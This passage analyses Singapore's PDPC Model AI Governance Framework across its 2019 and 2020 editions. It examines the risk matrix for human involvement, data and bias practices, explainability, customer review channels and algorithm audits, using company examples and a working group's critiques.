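Safety-critical systems have a separate rule. The company should ensure that a person can take control and that the AI gives that person enough information to make meaningful decisions. If the person cannot take control, they should be able to shut the system down safely. The rule applies however unlikely the harm is, and it effectively excludes human-out-of-the-loop, which allows no override. But the PDPC did not define "safety-critical", so the company also decides whether the rule applies. In 2020 the PDPC weakened the rule slightly, from saying organisations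 "should ensure" these things to saying it "would be prudent" to do so.

### The online food store

The first edition illustrates the matrix with one example, an online store that wants to fully automate its food product recommendations based on customers' browsing and purchases. The store defines harm as recommending products that do not meet customers' perceived needs. The severity of harm is low, because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. Its probability may be high or low, depending on how well the system works. Because the severity is low, the store chooses a human-out-of-the-loop approach.

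This result does not depend on the probability of harm. By the same reasoning, the system could make any low-severity decision alone, however often it went wrong. That may be acceptable for groceries, but many small harms can add up, as they could in this example. The PDPC also suggested that the store review its approach regularly, since the system might consistently promote sugary drinks to certain people. Given heightened concern about diabetes, the store should then consider adjusting the model to promote them less.

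The store's original definition of harm did not cover this problem, because a customer who likes sugary drinks and sees more of them is getting recommendations that meet a perceived need. The store notices the harm only by looking beyond individual recommendations to their effect on health over time. Its remedy is also outside the matrix, because it changes what the system recommends but not the level of human involvement. The example is therefore a good argument for regular review, and it also shows how much a company's risk assessment depends on its initial definition of harm. In the second edition, the PDPC kept the store but removed the sugary drinks, leaving only a general statement that the store regularly reassesses the risk.

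The PDPC called the example simple and invited companies to test the method on harder cases. It did not work through any harder cases itself in 2019, and it dropped the discussion paper's example, in which likely and severe harm pointed to human-in-the-loop, so the first edition has no worked case for any high-severity decision. A footnote in the discussion paper had added that a company's choice of human-in-the-loop did not necessarily mean that the risk was high. A company could probably guess that a person should decide when harm is likely and severe. Severe but rare harm would be harder to judge, because it could justify either human approval of every decision or only human supervision.

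### Objections and the 2020 changes

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI objected that this area assumes AI that makes decisions. It thought that the method of matching human oversight to risk would work for any kind of AI, and that the PDPC needed only to broaden the wording and examples and rename the area "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight". The group's own examples included a program that writes prose while a person adds constraints, such as a request for a particular emotion.

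The group did not object to the matrix in its paragraph-by-paragraph comments. It did not comment on the food store or on the two paragraphs that describe the matrix, and elsewhere it recommended using the matrix to decide how much protection a system needs against attack. Its criticisms were about what goes into the ratings. It wanted companies to measure risks and track them throughout deployment. It also asked them to consider false positives and false negatives separately, compare them with the errors people make, and set the level of oversight accordingly. Ngee Ann Polytechnic's system illustrates why the type of error matters. Wrongly inviting a student to interview takes up some of the lecturers' time, whereas wrongly rejecting one may deprive the student of a place, so the polytechnic put its human reviewers where the more serious error could occur.

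The title the PDPC chose in 2020 partly matched the group's proposal. It replaced the "decision-making model" with "the level of human involvement" but kept "AI-augmented decision-making". The PDPC explained only that the new title reflected the content more accurately. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) used the same title in its regional guide on AI governance.

The second edition also extends the matrix to harm to organisations, and makes clear that probability and severity are not the only factors to consider. A footnote lists others:

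- whether the harm is physical or intangible;
- whether it is reversible, and whether the individual can obtain recourse;
- whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful in practice.

Reversibility fills a gap, since a company can correct a wrongly refused loan more easily than a wrong amputation. Feasibility, by contrast, concerns the difficulty of oversight rather than harm. The PDPC's examples are high-speed financial trading, where a human-in-the-loop would be unfeasible, and driverless vehicles, where it would be impractical. Both can cause serious losses or injuries. The PDPC did not explain what a company should do when the potential harm is severe enough to require a person's involvement but the system is too fast to allow it, though the new supervisory definition of human-over-the-loop offers one answer.

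Two company examples show how the factors are applied. Suade Labs, which sells software for complying with financial regulation, chose human-in-the-loop because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge and a mistake could be costly for its clients. This gave the framework the high-severity example it had lacked in 2019. The ride-hailing company Grab chose human-out-of-the-loop for matching drivers with passengers because it makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute, too many for people to review, and a poor match rarely endangers anyone. Both of Grab's reasons favour leaving humans out, so its example does not show what to do in the harder case where a decision could cause serious harm but must be made too quickly for human review.

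### The UCARE.AI case

The case study annexed to the first edition describes a system that UCARE.AI built to estimate patients' bills before admission at four Singapore hospitals owned by Parkway Pantai. The annex reports a fourfold improvement in accuracy over the hospitals' previous method but gives no underlying figures.

Navarro (2020), in *Keeping a close AI on the future*, an article on the IMDA's website, put the accuracy of estimates at 23% before the system and 82% after it, about 3.6 times as high, which rounds to four. According to Koh, in *Parkway Pantai hospitals launch AI-powered predictive hospital bill estimation system in Singapore*, the 82% was an average and meant that all patients would eventually receive estimates within 18% of the final bill. An average does not guarantee this, because some estimates could miss by far more while others were nearly exact.

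The improvement looks smaller when measured by the size of the errors. Yan, a data scientist who presented the project at a conference in March 2019, reported that the average error had fallen by 55%. A second measure, which gives more weight to large errors, had fallen by 60%. These are substantial gains for patients, but smaller than "fourfold" suggests.

Yan also said that the developers deliberately made the system more likely to overestimate than to underestimate, to manage patients' expectations. The annex does not mention this choice. An underestimate can leave a patient with an unexpected debt, while an overestimate might put someone off treatment. The developers may well have chosen correctly, but the second area is meant to make this kind of judgement about harm explicit.

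The annex labels the system "human-out-of-the-loop" without using the matrix to rate probability or severity. It then describes a manual override that allows people to terminate the algorithms safely, although the framework defines human-out-of-the-loop as having no override. The two can be consistent if the label refers to individual estimates, which nobody has to approve, and the override to the whole system, but the PDPC's definitions did not make that distinction. Human-over-the-loop was not a clear fit either, because the 2019 definition described people adjusting an algorithm's parameters, not stopping it. The supervisory definition of 2020 would have suited the system better.

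The Non-Profit Working Group on AI rejected the annex's suggestion that a human-centric design could justify taking people out of the loop. It argued that human-centric design and human involvement are separate questions, because a system can harm people's interests even if a person checks every decision. It also pointed out that the case did not identify anyone at UCARE.AI as responsible for AI or mention staff training.

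For the second edition, the PDPC moved the case to the compendium and rewrote it. In the new version, two data science leads develop models for the same problem, a team that includes the chief executive validates the results, and medical advisers check the output before it goes to the client. The PDPC also dropped the label "human-out-of-the-loop" without replacing it, although several other companies in the compendium name their model of human involvement.

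The rewritten case also describes two safeguards for patients. Financial counsellors go through the estimate with them on or before the day of admission, and the hospital guarantees the price it first quoted for six procedures. Companies use the matrix to rate the severity of harm, but Parkway Pantai's guarantee also reduces it without involving a person in the calculation, because the hospital bears the cost of an underestimate.

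## Operations management and communication with customers

The framework's third area, "operations management", covers an AI system's data and model. The fourth, "customer relationship management" (renamed "stakeholder interaction and communication" in 2020), covers what a company tells the people its AI affects and how they can respond to a decision.

### Preparing the data

In the 2019 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, the PDPC organised operations around three phases, which it adapted from material on Microsoft's Azure cloud service:

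1. Data preparation: the company formats and cleans its raw data.
2. Algorithms: it applies methods such as decision trees or neural networks, examines the results and repeats the process until it finds the most useful model.
3. Chosen model: the model produces probability scores, which an application uses to make predictions or decisions, or to trigger actions.

A company may go back and forth between the phases. A department inside the company should own the model and decide whether to deploy it, even if an outside supplier trains it.

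Much of the advice on data is about knowing its lineage, meaning where it came from, how it moved through the company and how it changed. Backward lineage traces data from its end use to its source, forward lineage traces it from source to end use, and end-to-end lineage combines the two. A company would need backward lineage to look for the cause of a strange result, and forward lineage to find out what a faulty source has affected. The PDPC accepted that origins can be hard to establish, for instance when a trusted third party has mixed data from several sources. In such cases, it advised companies to assess the risk of using the data.

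The PDPC also listed eight factors that affect data quality:

- how accurately the data describes the people or things in it;
- whether it is complete;
- whether it comes from a credible source;
- how recent it is;
- whether it is relevant, given the context in which someone collected it;
- how well the company has joined data from different sets;
- whether a machine can readily use it;
- whether people have filtered, labelled or edited it.

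In 2018 the PDPC had suggested going further by giving datasets a "veracity score", which developers could use when choosing a model, but it dropped the scores in 2019. The list is still useful as a checklist, but it doesn't help a company decide when data is too poor to use.

### Bias and separate datasets

The first edition covers two common types of bias in data, selection bias and measurement bias. Selection bias occurs when the data does not fully represent the conditions in which the model will work. One form is omission bias, which affects a facial recognition system trained only on Asian faces but intended for a population that includes other people. Another is what the PDPC called stereotype bias. Its example was a weekday count of vehicles in the central business district, which would include too few bicycles to represent transport in Singapore as a whole. Measurement bias comes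 from the device that collects the data, such as a camera with its colour filter turned off.

To reduce bias, a company can collect data from a variety of reliable sources and keep it as complete as possible. The PDPC warned against removing attributes too early, because this can hide bias. A lender that deletes every record of applicants' race, for example, can no longer easily check whether it treats racial groups differently.

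The Non-Profit Working Group on AI objected that this passage confuses statistical bias with prejudice. Undercounting bicycles makes a transport model inaccurate, but it is not unfair to anyone. A model can also learn a real pattern from representative data and still discriminate, as Amazon's recruiting tool did. The gap is serious because a company could follow all the advice on selection and measurement bias and still build a tool like Amazon's. The PDPC had made a related distinction in 2018, when it separated the completeness of data from a company's responsibility to avoid discriminatory decisions.

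The advice on testing partly fills the gap. A company should use separate datasets to train the model, test its accuracy and validate it. (Many practitioners swap the last two terms, using validation data to compare models and test data for the final check.) Where applicable, it should also test the model on different demographic groups to see whether any is systematically better or worse off. That check could have exposed the Amazon problem. A company that has too little data to divide, or that adapts a model someone else has trained, should be aware of the risk of bias and put safeguards in place.

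### Explaining and recording decisions

For the model itself, the PDPC recommended three ways to make algorithms more transparent: explainability, repeatability and traceability.

A company can achieve explainability by explaining how the algorithm works, how it uses the algorithm's predictions in its decisions, or both. The second is much easier. For example, a bank could explain that it refuses applicants below a certain score without explaining how the model calculates the score. The company should also document how it trained and selected the model, and describe the system's design and expected behaviour in its product information. If necessary, it should ask the supplier for help.

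The PDPC allowed companies to withhold details that would help criminals avoid detection, for example in fraud prevention, or that would expose confidential business information. The exception for crime detection is narrow, but the one for confidential information could cover almost any commercial model.

Repeatability means the system consistently gives the same result in the same scenario. Traceability means the company has documented the decision-making process in a way that is easy to understand. The company can keep an audit trail or install a "black box recorder" that captures all incoming data. In a self-driving car, the recorder logs the car's position and when the system takes control, develops a fault or asks the driver to take over. The company can use these records to investigate a failure and, later, as training data.

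### When nobody can explain the model

In 2018 the PDPC set verification as the minimum for systems that a company could not explain. It suggested borrowing methods from ordinary software, such as testing and monitoring during operation, usually with human oversight. In 2019 it asked for less, saying that where explanation is not practicable, companies "can consider documenting the repeatability of results", although this "is not an equivalent alternative to explainability".

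The PDPC did not give a reason for the caveat, but a good one is that a model can be consistently unfair. A lender's model that unfairly marks down everyone from one neighbourhood every time will pass a repeatability test. The 2018 minimum was more demanding, at least for companies that chose a sensible standard, because verification compares a system's results with a standard and not only with its own earlier results.

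The PDPC put its test for fairness, counterfactual fairness testing, under the heading "repeatability", so the 2019 advice is better than that word suggests. The working group wanted the test to have its own paragraph because it is about fairness, not consistency. It also wanted a warning that companies need the test even if their models never receive demographic data, because other information can act as a proxy. It wrote that people in Singapore often use language as a proxy for race. To detect this kind of discrimination, a company would have to change the applicant's language as well as their recorded race.

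The first edition dropped verifiability from its main text, but verification remained in a case study, where UCARE.AI described continuously checking its estimates against real results. The working group noticed this and asked the PDPC to put verifiability back into the main text. Hospital bill estimates are particularly well suited to verification because every patient eventually receives a final bill to compare with the estimate. Verification is harder for a lender, which never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

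### Tuning, monitoring and the 2020 additions

A model can become outdated as customers change their behaviour, so the PDPC advised companies to tune it regularly with new data. They may also need to tune it when their objectives, risks or values change. Retraining can cause what the PDPC called reinforcement bias, in which the model learns from its own earlier decisions because the new data has already passed through it.

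The PDPC advised making tests as varied as the real setting, and gave the example of a warehouse robot that has to avoid people. If everyone in the tests wears a white lab coat, the robot may learn to avoid only people in white coats. The PDPC also advised active monitoring after deployment but did not specify what to monitor. The working group suggested tracking outcomes for each demographic group and shutting the system down automatically if it began to favour one significantly. The company could then return to an earlier stable version or switch to a method without AI.

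The second edition, the 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, added three measures:

- Robustness is a system's ability to cope with errors and unexpected input. Companies can test it with foreseeable mistakes, or work with developers on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail.
- Reproducibility means that an independent team can get the same results from the company's documentation. Repeatability, by contrast, is something the company checks internally.
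- Auditability is a system's readiness for an assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes.

The PDPC also told companies to concentrate on the features with the greatest impact on people, since applying every measure to every algorithm might cost too much. It considered explainability (or repeatability), robustness and regular tuning essential enough to apply generally, to varying extents. It described reproducibility, auditability and traceability as more resource-intensive and perhaps relevant only to certain features. Traceability, one of the three main measures in 2019, thus became closer to optional. This is a loss for anyone who later wants to challenge a decision, because an investigator needs the records.

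One company example is more exact than anything in the PDPC's own advice on bias. Pymetrics, which assesses job applicants, applies the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice. If its model selects 50 out of 100 men, it must select at least 40 out of 100 equally qualified women. The rule is crude, but it gives the company a clear threshold, and the company adjusts any model that fails.

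The working group's broadest criticism was that this whole area assumes machine learning. It pointed out that expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists, depend more on choosing the right specialists and reference books than on training data. Robots need safety guarantees, and large online systems need staff who can respond quickly to errors. The group wanted the PDPC to add guidance for all of these. In 2020 the PDPC instead stated that the framework was "mainly applicable to machine learning models", while still calling it "algorithm-agnostic". The new wording makes the scope clearer, but companies that use other kinds of AI still have little operational advice.

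### Disclosure, opting out and review

In the fourth area, the PDPC advised companies to disclose their use of AI and to consider explaining how a decision may affect someone and whether it is reversible. It said the language should be easy to understand and suggested checking it with readability tests such as the Gunning Fog Index. Each company should have a policy on what it will explain, either to customers in general or to individuals who ask about a particular decision.

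Companies should test the user interface before deployment. Those that use a chatbot can tell people that they are not talking to a human, and should tell them if their replies will train the system. The PDPC warned that some users may deliberately use bad language or give random replies, which would affect the chatbot's training.

The advice on opting out became more cautious between 2018 and 2019. In the discussion paper, the PDPC acknowledged that an opt-out could be inefficient, technically unfeasible or bad for competitiveness. It still concluded that companies "should consider providing an option for opt out", because this could build trust, especially where a decision had a significant impact. In the first edition, companies "should consider carefully when deciding whether to provide" one. They should weigh six factors:

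- the degree of risk or harm to individuals;
- whether the harm is reversible;
- whether there is another way to make the decision;
- the cost or trade-offs of that alternative;
- the complexity and inefficiency of running two systems;
- technical feasibility.

Only the first two factors concern the individual. The other four mostly give a company reasons to refuse an opt-out. In return, the PDPC added a fallback that the 2018 text lacked. A company that decides not to offer an opt-out should consider another form of recourse, such as a review of the decision.

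The first edition describes two channels for customers. Through a feedback channel, which the company's data protection officer might run, they can ask questions and correct inaccurate personal data. Through a review channel, they can ask the company to reconsider an important decision. If the decision was fully automated and had a material impact, the PDPC considered it reasonable to offer a review by a person on request. If a person had reviewed the decision before confirming it, the PDPC considered it no different from a decision made without AI.

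The working group disagreed with that last point because a person who chooses between AI-generated options might have thought of different ones without the AI, and may also become complacent, like the driver of a semi-autonomous car. The group thought the company should consider whether the AI was explainable and whether the reviewer had understood it. In 2020 the PDPC removed the passage about decisions that a person had already reviewed, so the second edition no longer gives companies that reason to refuse a request.

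The area's new title replaces "customer" with "stakeholder", which reflects a wider audience that includes regulators, employees and society at large, but the detailed advice covers only consumers and other organisations. For consumers, the PDPC added suggestions such as preference settings and a channel for contesting certain decisions. For organisations that buy AI, it listed what to ask the supplier, including the source of the training data and the safeguards against bias. This helps because a company cannot explain a purchased system to its customers if the supplier will not explain it to the company. LawTech.Asia had commented in 2019 that the PDPC could elaborate on some of its guidelines, and the PDPC did so in this area.

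### A refused loan

The following case combines separate examples and rules from the first edition, which mentions loans in several places. Neither edition follows a single decision from the data to the customer's complaint.

A bank uses AI to process loan applications without human involvement. It has traced the lineage of its repayment data, tested the model on different demographic groups and told applicants that it uses AI. When the model rejects an applicant, the bank tells them, "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". It gives this counterfactual explanation rather than describing the model's internal logic, which the PDPC thought might not enlighten "the man in the street".

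This explanation is useful because it tells the applicant what to change while revealing little about the bank's model. But it does not show whether the bank was right to give debt so much weight, or whether a higher income would also have been enough. It also differs from the counterfactual fairness test, in which the bank changes the applicant's demographic group instead of the debt and the applicant does not see the result.

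The PDPC's other sample explanation would have revealed more. In 2019 the PDPC suggested showing people examples of users with similar profiles who "received a different decision", which could help an applicant spot inconsistent treatment. In 2020 it changed "different" to "similar", which gives applicants less reason to object because they see only similar people who received a similar decision.

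If the bank has overstated the applicant's debt, the applicant can correct the figure through the feedback channel, and the bank can run the application again. If the figure is right but misleading, perhaps because the applicant has just sold a house and is about to repay the debt, the applicant needs a person to review the decision. The PDPC's rule supports a review, since the decision was fully automated and a refusal is probably material. The first edition notes that a poor credit rating may lead other lenders to refuse as well, but that the applicant may be able to reverse the decision with more evidence of creditworthiness.

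The review may still fail. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned that people may find it hard to identify, understand or fix the errors of machine learning systems. It noted that people who challenge decisions may be outliers, whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data. The house seller could easily be one of them. A reviewer who reruns the model will get the same refusal, particularly if the model is repeatable. To help the applicant, the reviewer needs the records of the original decision, the new evidence and the authority to overrule the model. The PDPC recommended keeping records but did not specify what authority a reviewer should have.

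### Algorithm audits

If the applicant suspects that the model itself is unfair, someone has to examine the algorithm, because reviewing one decision is not enough. In 2018 the PDPC listed access to algorithms and audits among the practices that promote traceability. It wrote that good audits "can foster consumer trust", whether or not every company should conduct them. It advised companies to consider the expertise required, commercial confidentiality and how far the results would help them answer to regulators, affected individuals and others.

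By 2019 the PDPC had moved most of its advice on audits to an annex and limited them to cases where a company needed to discover how an algorithm actually operated. Either a regulator with jurisdiction over the company would request the audit, or the AI supplier would carry it out to help a customer answer a regulator. In 2020 the PDPC tied the regulator's request to a "forensic investigation" and added that audits should normally take place only when they would clearly benefit such an investigation.

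The PDPC gave several reasons for restraint. Audits take time and money, and may require outside experts. Most individuals and organisations may not understand the audit report. Algorithms can also be commercially valuable, and in 2020 the PDPC specified that they might be or contain trade secrets.

Cost is a good reason not to audit every system, but the other two reasons are weaker. A customer may not understand an audit report, but a journalist, researcher or consumer association could explain it. The PDPC itself suggested in 2020 that auditors sign non-disclosure agreements to protect trade secrets. The working group's proposal for public testing would also help protect them, because members of the public would submit queries to part of the system and check the answers for fairness without seeing how it worked inside.

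The annex also conflicts with other parts of the framework. Both editions list auditability as an optional ethical principle, under which "interested third parties" should be able to probe and review an algorithm's behaviour. The PDPC wrote in the 2020 section on auditability that evaluations by internal or external auditors can make a system more trustworthy, which is close to its view in 2018. A company may therefore still commission an audit voluntarily, but no outsider except a regulator has a recognised way to ask for one.

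The working group had asked for specific events that could lead to an audit, such as a system starting to favour one demographic group heavily, but the PDPC did not add any. An applicant refused by a bank would have to persuade a regulator to investigate, with little evidence beyond the bank's own explanation.
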